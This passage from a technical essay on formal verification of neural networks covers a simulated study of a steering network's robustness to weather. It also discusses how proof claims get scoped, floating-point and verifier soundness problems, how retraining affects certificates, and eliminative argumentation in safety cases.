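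4. Setting the drift equal to 0.668 m gives δ = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

#### The criterion

This tolerance describes an error that persists, so one bad frame should not count against it. The researchers therefore use an average. Let Δ_p(s) be the steering on the blended image at pose p minus the steering on the clear frame at the same pose. The network gets a certificate for a condition if

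|average of Δ_p(s_p) over the 133 poses| ≤ 0.0120, for every choice of s_1, …, s_133 between 0 and 1

Every pose has its own strength. Testing only ten strengths at each pose would require 10^133 combinations, but the verifier can avoid this because the poses do not interact. The largest possible average is therefore the average of the largest deviations at each pose. The verifier, a bound-propagation method called CROWN, divides the range of s into 16 pieces at each pose and bounds each piece separately. The resulting 2,128 calculations take a few minutes on a graphics processor. With four pieces instead of 16, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, so the number of pieces belongs in the scope statement.

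The researchers had first tried to judge each network by its worst single frame. That rejected networks that drove cleanly.

### What the verifier found

Nine of the 16 cases (four networks under four conditions) received certificates. Four of the nine are vacuous because they cover clear weather, where the "degraded" frame is the clear frame itself. Every blend of the two is then the same image, so the deviation is zero for any network, even one that always steers hard left. The researchers mark these four cases as vacuous in their results, but someone who only counted certificates would report nine out of 16, when the informative figure is five out of 12.

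Asking whether a deliberately bad system would pass is a good general way to find vacuous results. A proof can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other, which leaves the verified set empty, as in the demonstration program where a bit had to be both 0 and 1.

On the highway, all six informative verdicts match the simulated driving. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds based on when highway laps began to leave the lane. On the arterial road, the verdict depends on the quantifier over s. The table gives the average deviation as a multiple of the tolerance, so values below −1 or above 1 are violations.

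| Arterial case | Full strength only | Worst single strength for the whole route | Different strength at each pose | Laps driven at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | At least 1.01 | Leaves the lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | At least 1.87 | Leaves the lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Within ±1 | Within ±1 | 1.179 | Stays in, worst offset 1.95 ft |
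| Mixed-trained, night | Within ±1 | Within ±1 | −1.210 | Stays in, worst offset 1.00 ft |

#### Failures at intermediate strengths

If the researchers had checked only the full-strength images, they would have certified the clear-trained network for fog and low sun, even though it left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Verifying over all strengths exposed violations at intermediate ones, which testing only in clear weather and full fog would miss.

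The researchers say the intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. I don't think this can be the whole explanation. The car drove its laps at full strength, where the average deviation was only 0.69 and 0.37 of the tolerance, so it left its lane under conditions that satisfied the criterion. The researchers have predicted the failures at intermediate strengths but still plan to test them by driving.

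The average can hide a serious local error. Suppose a network is off by ten times the tolerance at 13 consecutive poses and exact at the other 120. Its average error is 130/133, or about 0.98, of the tolerance, so it passes. The car takes about 19 seconds to drive through those 13 poses, and an error of that size would take it out of its lane in less than 0.6 seconds. The step from "the average is within tolerance" to "the car stays in its lane" is therefore a side-claim, and the laps in fog and low sun are evidence against it.

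#### Good drivers without certificates

The mixed-trained network drove well in fog and at night but could not be certified for either. For each pose, the researchers found a specific strength at which the network's steering breaks the criterion. These cases are therefore refuted, rather than left undecided by a loose bound as one would normally suspect, and no sound verifier could have certified them.

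The simulator applies a condition evenly along the whole road, so no lap could have contained such a combination. Whether the combination matters depends on the intended use. Real fog is often patchy, so a developer whose safety claim covers patchy fog should take the first of these refusals seriously, even though real patches would not change in the worst possible way every 14 metres.

On the arterial road, only the mixed-trained network in low sun had an informative certificate. In the laps, that network also drove worst in low sun, with an offset of 2.19 feet against a budget of 2.19 feet. It strayed much less at night, when it had no certificate. The certificate limits how much low sun changes the steering, and the network was already up to 1.30 feet off centre in clear weather.

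### Limits that are easy to miss

The study took place entirely in a simulator, with one camera as the only sensor. The method needs a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same position, which a real drive cannot supply. The network controls only the steering. The study excludes the two intersections on the arterial road because a separate expert controller drives through them.

The speed of 20 mph matters because the tolerance falls with the square of the speed. At 40 mph, all else being equal, the tolerance would be 0.0030, and the certificates would need to be recalculated even though neither the network nor the images had changed.

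A blend also differs from thinner fog. In the standard physical model, fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Suppose full fog removes 10% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 95% of the contrast of a distant one. The blend at s = 0.5 removes half as much from each, 5% and 47.5%, while real fog at half the density would remove about 5% and 78%. At night the blends are even stranger because they show headlights at half strength in a half-dark scene.

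The researchers know that such differences can matter. They had tried a physical formula for fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog.

They fitted the 1.85 seconds on the highway and reused it on the arterial road. The highway verdicts hold over a range of values that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time, but the arterial verdicts are more sensitive to the choice. At 1.5 seconds the tolerance would be about 52% larger, so the 1.01 in the table would fall to 0.66, the 1.179 and 1.210 would fall to about 0.78 and 0.80, and none of them would count as a violation.

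Finally, the criterion measures each network against its own steering in clear weather. A network that always steered straight ahead would have zero deviation in every condition and get every certificate. The researchers therefore require each network to drive clear laps first, so the certificates are useful only together with those tests.

### The completed scope statement

This is the scope statement for the mixed-trained network on the arterial road.

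| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | The released weights of the mixed-trained arterial network, with 101,888 ReLU neurons; images from CARLA 0.9.16 |
| Verified set | At 133 poses, one every eighth control step: every blend of the clear frame with the frame for one degraded condition, with any strength at each pose |
| Property and threshold | The route average of steering minus clear-frame steering stays within ±0.0120 of maximum steering |
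| Assumptions | For lane keeping: blends represent the weather; an average within the tolerance keeps the car in its lane; errors last 1.85 seconds; the speed is 20 mph; the network steers well in clear weather |
| Tool and settings | CROWN in its basic form, 16 pieces per pose |
| Counts | Low sun proved; fog and night refuted; clear weather vacuous; none undecided |
| Not covered | Real roads and cameras, intersections, other speeds, speed control, rain, snow, glare, dust, combinations of conditions, retrained networks |

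The assumptions in the table are side-claims, needed only to get from the mathematical result to a claim about a car. The result is true at any speed.

### An overclaim and its correction

Someone summarizing the study might write:

> Formal verification proves that the steering network keeps the car in its lane in low sun of any strength.

A correct version is longer:

> Blending the clear and low-sun frames from 133 positions on one simulated arterial road changes the average steering of this version of the mixed-trained network by at most 1.2% of maximum steering from its average on the clear frames. This holds for every blend, even if the strength differs at each position. In separate simulated laps at 20 mph in full low sun, the network stayed in its lane, with a worst offset of 2.19 feet against a limit of 2.19 feet.

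Each change repairs a different mistake:

- "Keeps the car in its lane" becomes a limit on average steering, since nobody proved anything about the path of the car. This is the most important repair.
- "Low sun of any strength" becomes blends of two frames, because a real sun at an intermediate height may produce images outside that set.
- "The steering network" becomes one version of one network. The researchers trained sixteen more mixed-trained networks for the arterial road and put them through 83 laps against a stricter standard. None passed, so a good result for one set of weights says little about the next.
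- The 133 positions and the simulated road stop a reader from applying the result to other roads.
- "Compared with its steering on the clear frames" shows that the proof is about a change in steering and leaves open whether the steering was right to begin with.
- The second sentence reports the laps separately, so that nobody mistakes test evidence for part of the proof. It also gives the offset, which is uncomfortably close to the limit.

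The correct version is too long for a headline. A short one that is still true would be "low sun causes little change in one network's average steering in simulation".

### Established ways of declaring scope

Developers of conventional software have been writing down the limits of their proofs for much longer, and some of their conventions would work well for neural networks.

#### seL4's list of assumptions

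seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. *seL4*, an article about the proof in *Communications of the ACM*, puts its assumptions in the abstract: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code are all correct. This is a good place for them, as many people read no further.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a fuller list in plain language. It gives sizes where it can, such as about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code. The compiler is no longer an assumption on some processors, because an automatic tool now checks the compiled program. Some assumptions create work for the user. For example, certain devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so anyone who installs one has to verify its driver too.

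The list also includes an assumption that is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the developers write that "we know this not to be the case". The proof therefore rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

The prover can check mechanically that such a list is complete for the kernel's C code. According to *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, it starts from the kernel's entry points and follows every call. The whole proof fails unless each function it reaches has a proof or an explicit assumption. No equivalent check exists for the physical world. According to seL4, the prover cannot confirm that the conditions for one part of the memory model are complete, and readers have to trust the developers there. A list of weather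 conditions for a steering network can't be mechanically checked for completeness either.

#### Soundiness

Most tools that analyse ordinary programs are deliberately unsound in places. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Benjamin Livshits and nine other researchers, notes that practically all whole-program analyses skip some difficult language features, such as code that a program generates and runs as it executes. Handling these features soundly would often make the results too vague to use. The manifesto proposes the word "soundy" for an analysis that is sound apart from a known set of deliberate exceptions, and asks researchers to state these exceptions and how much they matter.

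The manifesto defends the exceptions but objects to leaving them unstated. The word "soundy" is also useful in a safety case, but only with a list of the exceptions, because without one a reviewer knows that there are gaps but not where they are. A neural-network verifier that ignores rounding errors would be soundy in this sense, and its scope statement should list that exception.

#### Assumptions attached to each claim

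A single list of a tool's assumptions does not show which results depend on which assumption. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) attaches the assumptions to individual claims in the program. One annotation records and names an assumption at the line where the tool makes it. Another marks a claim as verified and lists the assumptions its proof relies on. A claim is fully verified if some tool proved it without assumptions, partially verified if it was proved only under assumptions, and unverified if no tool proved it.

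Their example is a short function that takes two objects, each holding a non-zero number. If the numbers have the same sign, it reverses the sign of the first. It then multiplies them, and the result should always be negative. A widely used checker raises no warning, but it silently assumes that the two objects are distinct and that no multiplication exceeds the range of a 32-bit number.

Both assumptions can fail. If the two objects are actually one object holding 3, reversing the sign of the first number changes both to −3, and the product is 9. If the numbers are 50,000 and −50,000, the true product of −2.5 billion does not fit in 32 bits, so the computer gets 1,794,967,296.

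With the annotations, the claim left to check is "either all the assumptions hold, or the result is negative anyway". A testing tool can then look for inputs that violate an assumption. In the researchers' experiment, the tool found both errors with this guidance but only the first without it. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, developed the idea of aiming tests at whatever the verifier did not prove.

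The same approach would suit the steering study. The low-sun certificate explicitly assumes that blends represent the weather, so the most useful new tests would render the sun at intermediate heights and compare the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends. The annotations cover only compromises that the tool's developers know about. As Christakis and colleagues point out, the annotations do not protect against bugs in the checker.

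#### The ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC is strongest on how to specify the verified set and the property. A domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, must have clearly defined attributes, such as a maximum sentence length. A "stability criterion", which tests whether the output stays the same, must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A "sensitivity criterion", which tests how much the output varies, must define the domain and the thresholds. The steering study easily meets the definition of a sensitivity criterion.

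That minimum covers two of the seven fields. A developer could satisfy it without recording the network version, the verifier settings or the number of undecided cases. But the standard distinguishes the same three outcomes as the counts field, so the counts would fit beside the criterion.

It also sensibly treats two networks as comparable only if they perform the same task and the developer checks the same objective on the same domain. Under this rule, a highway certificate is not comparable to an arterial one. ISO/IEC's draft of the next part of the series defines stability as invariant output "under specified perturbations", so the definition itself includes the scope.

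#### A limit on the size of the input

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) summarizes its result as proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The actual claim is much more specific than "123 libraries are secure," which is how a hurried reader could interpret the summary.

The work began with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project turned these tests into formal specifications, and the AI system Claude then proved that the specifications hold for all inputs up to a fixed size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239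 entry points, about two per library, but not functions that none of the tests calls. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

The choice of processor greatly limits what the proofs cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used. The same library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions, so these proofs do not apply to it. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs during the work. If a proof depends on one of those patches, it does not cover the program without that patch.

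Anthropic is publishing the specifications that Claude could not prove along with a selection of the proofs, which helps with the counts. Developers can also enforce the 64 MB limit in use, by having their program measure each file and reject any that are too large before passing them to the library. A car has no comparable way to check whether its camera image is a blend of two simulator frames.

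## Checking that the proof applies to the deployed system

A certificate is a statement about a mathematical function, but the deployed system is a program on a particular machine. Before relying on the certificate, a developer has to check that the program uses the same weights, prepares its inputs in the same way and uses arithmetic that the proof covers. The developer also has to check that the verifier is trustworthy and the proof is current. Checking in this order makes sense because the first checks take minutes, and if one fails, the rest can be pointless.

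### Weights and preprocessing

To check the weights, the developer compares a cryptographic hash of the file that the verifier read with a hash of the file on the device. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The two hashes often differ because engineers routinely convert networks between formats, merge layers for speed or store the weights with fewer digits. If they differ, the developer has to run the verifier on the shipped file or show that both files define the same function.

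Preprocessing is what the program does to an image before the network receives it. A common step subtracts the average brightness and divides by a measure of spread. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the program divides by 0.25. A radius of 2/255 at the network's input then corresponds to a brightness change of only 0.5/255, half of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The certificate would be true, but its box would contain no image that the camera could produce other than the original.

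Resizing images can also affect whether a certificate applies. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, shrank photographs of Mars to 28 by 28 grey pixels before verifying networks on them, so their certificates cover changes to the small images. If a program shrinks images by averaging, changing every original pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so the certificate also covers those changes to the original. Some sharper resizing methods give certain pixels negative weight, which can make the change in the small image larger than ε.

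### Why a bound on the real-number network can miss the program's output

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers. The program uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the common 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit one. It rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Here is the same sum in two orders, in 64-bit arithmetic:

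1. 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0. Just above 2^53 the format can hold only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53.
2. 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, because no step needs rounding.

The number format matters too. 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products in an order that depends on the software and hardware. A graphics processor, for example, splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the parts. *TAO* (2025) describes a system for checking neural-network computations. It lists such sums, the merging of several operations into one, and variations in scheduling as reasons why deployed networks don't always reproduce their outputs.

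Careful verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the exact answer always lies inside. The program's answer may still lie outside. A verifier that adds in the second order above has nothing to round and reports the interval [1, 1], while a program that adds in the first order outputs 0. If the verifier also uses the first order, it gets [2^53, 2^53 + 2] after one step and [0, 2] after the next, which contains both answers.

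*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce in its environment, which includes the hardware, software, number format and any randomness in the order of operations.

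Their main theoretical result is that the first kind of soundness does not imply the second. Interval bounds always contain the exact value, and they contain the program's output if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the program. But if the environment allows any order, some inputs and orders will always produce an output outside the verifier's bounds. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve this. More elaborate methods such as CROWN have the same problem, because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the task is to add fixed numbers.

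The three researchers also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit-recognition networks that they had built to expose the gap. These networks could classify 98.11% of test digits correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. One network switched between these two accuracies when the same graphics processor ran images in batches of ten instead of one at a time. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the 100 test images on any of these networks. Each of the ten configurations failed on at least two networks, so none of the tested verifiers was practically sound.

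One of the two networks that defeated every verifier never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because the orders of arithmetic operations that a complex environment might use are hard to list. The other network behaves differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and developers often encounter both precisions.

### Fixing the environment

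Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier, which they do not offer, would need a deterministic environment, where the order of operations, precision and rounding are the same on every run, and would have to model every detail of that environment exactly. Bound propagation would then be practically sound. A developer would have to fix the processor, library versions and batch size, and find out what order the program uses. *TAO* mentions tools that can recover the order, and libraries that make results reproducible, though these libraries slow the program down and require engineering effort.

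According to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers of the verification competition already check every submitted counterexample in a single version of the software that runs the networks, on an ordinary processor, which makes the verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the threshold could still get a different verdict on other software or hardware.

In principle, developers could avoid the problem by verifying the program's source code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a proof might find. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

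But software verifiers are not yet ready for this kind of proof. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, also omits too many implementation details for such proofs.

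### How much rounding matters without tampering

The networks that fooled all ten configurations were built deliberately. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on ordinary networks, using a tool that should be hard to fault because its code has been proved correct for networks that compute with real numbers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote the tool and its proof in Dafny, a language for machine-checked programs, and describe them in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*.

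The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a competitor. No change of size ε can overturn the result if

m > L·ε

For example, if m = 1.0, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most Lε = 0.6. This is less than m, so the certifier accepts. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, but the network rounds its own calculations.

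Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found no certified test image with a differently classified image nearby. This is good evidence that rounding was harmless for these networks at these distances, but the search was incomplete.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while accuracy hardly changed. On the altered digit classifier, the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of them at the normal distance. For the other two altered networks, it refuted 204 and 370. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not account for the size of the rounding errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, CORA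 and several other leading verifiers also assume real arithmetic.

Rounding is unlikely to be the biggest weakness in the safety case for a network that a developer trained in-house and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The argument still needs the side-claim that nobody has tampered with the weights, which is harder to support for a network downloaded from someone else.

A developer can also replace the side-claim with a calculation. Murray derives an upper limit E on the total effect of rounding and requires m − L·ε − E > 0. The limit holds for any order of summation, so the developer doesn't have to know the order. The extra requirement lowers certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% for digits and from 35.95% to 16.96% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In 64-bit arithmetic the extra requirement doesn't lower certified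 accuracy, and in 16-bit arithmetic it is so strict that no image passes.

Machine-checked proofs cover Murray's mathematics but not the program that applies it. The theory also excludes merged operations and special-purpose hardware whose rounding departs from the standard model, so it does not apply to every accelerator.

### Errors in the verifier

Tobler and colleagues had a practical reason to verify their certifier. They had found three faults in the code of an earlier one, by Leino and colleagues:

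- It could compute far too small an L for networks with small weights. On a network with weights rescaled to trigger the fault, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images that it had called robust.
- It certified any output in which all classes had the same score, at any distance, although a tie is as fragile as a result can be.
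- For networks with very tiny weights, its own rounding could make L equal to 0, so that no change to the input seemed to matter.

The earlier method also had a design weakness, because it estimated each layer's sensitivity with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, which can leave L too small. A sound certifier has to approach the true value from above.

Formally verifying a large, heavily optimized verifier is usually impractical, so its developers test it instead. But many hard verification problems have no known answer to test against. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. The organizers later found that the result was unsound.

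Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, get around this by training small networks with counterexamples planted in them. They kept 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find, across 26 networks. Each counterexample makes a property false, so any tool that claims to prove that property has a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their modes, claimed to prove all nine properties.

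Both errors came from a library that the two tools share. The affected networks contain a layer that slides a window over the image and averages the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so the bounds were wrong when it did not. The library's developers have fixed the fault. The episode also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code, so a developer who wants a second opinion should ask what the tools have in common.

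The competition adopted the idea, but every instance of the benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had a counterexample. A tool developer who knew this could avoid false proofs on the benchmark by never answering "proved". The 2026 edition mixed in properties that hold. Ladner and colleagues record eight penalties in that edition for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. The competition's overall error counts also include missing counterexamples, which do not put a false proof into a safety case. A developer choosing a tool should therefore check which kind of error it made.

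### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier can make a "proved" result equally easy to check by outputting a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that people then have to trust only the checker.

Suppose, for example, that a counterexample would need two values a and b with a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1 and a + b ≥ 3. Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The proof is a list of multipliers to apply to the inequalities before combining them, here 1, 1 and 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, however hard it was to find the list. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that rounding cannot affect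 the check.

The checker itself can have faults. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement with formal guarantees, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier, described in *PICID*, that writes its proofs in a standard format an independent checker can read. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

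Few verifiers produce proofs so far, partly because the proofs can be enormous. A verifier that splits a problem into thousands of pieces needs an argument for each one. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that removes unnecessary steps, cutting proof size by 37–82% on average and checking time by 30–88%. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require proofs from every entrant.

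A checked proof is the best available protection against bugs in a verifier, but it doesn't cover the deployed program's arithmetic, because it is still about the network as defined over real numbers.

### What retraining does to a certificate

Developers retrain networks regularly, and a new version may differ in robustness from the old one even when its design, data and accuracy are the same. Le and Cao tested this by changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. They trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, stopping each when it reached a set accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

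| Task and radius | Standard deviation of accuracy | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation of certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 0.057 points | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits, 0.007 | 0.057 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits, 0.008 | 0.057 points | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 0.198 points | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

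The digit networks were almost identical in accuracy, but the most and least robust differed by as much as 83 points. The radius explains some of this, because near 0.007 many images are close to the limit of what the verifier can certify, so a small difference between networks affects many of them. For most radii, the frost results vary much less, but still far more than accuracy does.

Le and Cao also compare these figures with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, which report gains of at most 9.85 points and no confidence intervals. This comparison is less convincing because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less between seeds.

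A developer could train ten networks and deploy the most robust. The certificates for that network would be valid, but its high score might not extend to other images. When Le and Cao split their 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher for digits, but as low as 0.311 for Mars frost. With only 50 images in each half, chance could move a score by up to about 7 points, which is as much as the frost networks differ at most of the radii. The low correlation may reflect the small sample more than the networks. Either way, the developer should measure the chosen network again on images that played no part in choosing it.

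### Which changes need a new proof

Retraining always needs a new proof, even if only the seed changed, and so does fine-tuning, because the old certificate is about different weights.

Quantization stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, but the rounding errors can add up. If every weight is rounded to the nearest 0.01, each can move by up to 0.005, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 can change by as much as 5. The default should be a new proof for the quantized network. Alternatively, some tools can bound the difference between the original and quantized networks over a whole set of inputs. If that bound is smaller than the margin in the old proof, the property still holds, at least in real arithmetic.

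New hardware or a different batch size changes the rounding but not the weights, so an argument may be enough to show that the proof still applies. Suppose the verifier proved that the correct class leads by at least 0.02 everywhere in the verified set, and a calculation shows that rounding in any order can change the lead by at most 0.0003. The lead is then at least 0.0197 on any processor that meets the calculation's assumptions. The developer needs the proven bound on the lead to make this argument, so it is useful for the verifier to report that bound as well as "proved".

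| Change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | A new proof |
| Quantization | A new proof, or a proved limit on the difference that is smaller than the old margin |
| New hardware, library or batch size, with a rounding limit that covers it | An argument that the old margin exceeds the limit |
| The same changes, when the proof depends on one exact order of operations | A new proof for the new order, or evidence that the order is unchanged |
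| New preprocessing | An argument that the resulting inputs stay in the verified set, or a new proof |
| A bug found in the verifier | A new run, unless the bug cannot affect this network or an independent checker has confirmed the proof |

Batch size is the easiest of these to overlook. An engineer may raise it to use a graphics processor more efficiently, without changing the network or knowing that a safety case depends on it. Batch size should therefore be under the same change control as the weights.

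## Looking for reasons the claim could be false

A certificate might not support the claim that cites it because of mismatched weights, rounding errors or bugs in the verifier. There are many other possible reasons, and a developer who wants the claim to be true is badly placed to notice them. To look for them deliberately, the developer can use eliminative argumentation, which means listing the reasons why a claim could be false, or why its support could be worthless, and trying to rule each one out.

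### Three kinds of defeater

The method comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) bases it on eliminative induction, an idea that Francis Bacon put forward in 1620 and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed in the twentieth century. In eliminative induction, a hypothesis gains support only when someone rules out a reason for doubting it. Evidence that agrees with the hypothesis but rules nothing out doesn't count, so fifty more laps in clear weather would not support a claim about fog.

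A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the earlier toy network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), the claim is "in service, the output never exceeds 0.25", and the evidence is the certificate for x2 = 0 and x1 between 0 and 1.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A log shows an output of 0.4, from x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9 |
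| Undermining | The evidence | The verifier read an old weights file |
| Undercutting | The inference | x2 can vary in service |

If the log is accurate, the claim is false. The old weights file and the varying x2 only remove support for it, so the claim might still be true. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If both his parents were foreigners who had not settled there, the inference fails, but Harry could have become British later.

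When the evidence is a partial proof, undercutting defeaters deserve the most attention because they can be true even if the proof has no errors, as with the reinstalled Wi-Fi key.

### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues also propose a measure of confidence. If developers have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, their confidence is i|n, read "i out of n". This can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one.

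Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply this to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review and a log with no user errors. They find six specific doubts and eliminate four. The two that remain are that the users in the trials may not have been typical and that the conditions may not have been typical, so they give their confidence as 4|6.

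The measure behaves very differently from an ordinary probability. Suppose a program has four blocks of code, and each has a one in a thousand chance of containing a gross error, meaning one that any run of the block would reveal. Before any test, the chance that the program has no gross errors is 0.999^4, or about 0.996. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it to 0.999. The same test raises confidence on the measure from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues find this more informative because it shows what the test achieved. But 3|4 doesn't reflect how unlikely gross errors were before the test, which someone deciding whether to release the program also needs to know.

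A more serious weakness is that the count depends on how people divide up the doubts. The same program has only two possible paths, and the test follows one of them, so an author who lists a doubt for each path gets 1|2 from the test that gave 3|4. Authors have even more freedom with a certificate. The toy network's certificate can be counted as eliminating one doubt ("some input in the set breaks the limit") or infinitely many, one for each input.

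An author can also inflate the score by adding trivial doubts and dismissing them. Ninety of these would turn the keypad case's 4|6 into 94|96, with the same two problems unresolved. The score also weights likely and unlikely doubts equally and omits any doubt that nobody thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept that scores from different arguments are not comparable, and they care mainly about the doubts that remain. A safety case should therefore name those doubts and can leave out the score.

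### A schema for using a proof

A proof is about a model, while a safety claim is about a system. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, give a general argument for getting from one to the other. The claim is that the system has some property, and the evidence is a theorem about a model of the system. They attach these defeaters:

- The proof has a bug.
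- The model is not credible, because its structure, its parameters or its assumed environment differ from the system's.
- The theorem does not express the property that people care about.

Each of these has a familiar example. Some of the proofs in libcrux had gone unchecked, the model of the Wi-Fi handshake ended before key installation, and the steering network theorem is about average steering rather than the car's position in its lane.

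Goodenough and Weinstock's realistic example is an engine that only an authenticated user should be able to start. A proof shows that, in a model of the authentication protocol, an unauthenticated user can never reach the state "start engine". As evidence that the model is credible, they note that a tool derived it from the actual code and that its internal consistency checks pass. They also check that every state in the model is reachable, because the theorem would hold vacuously in a model where nobody can start the engine.

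Their remaining support is that the proof failed on earlier versions of the model. This is useful because it shows that the theorem can fail. But it could also be a warning sign, because a developer who revises a model until the proof succeeds may have removed the fault from the model and left it in the engine.

### The triangle

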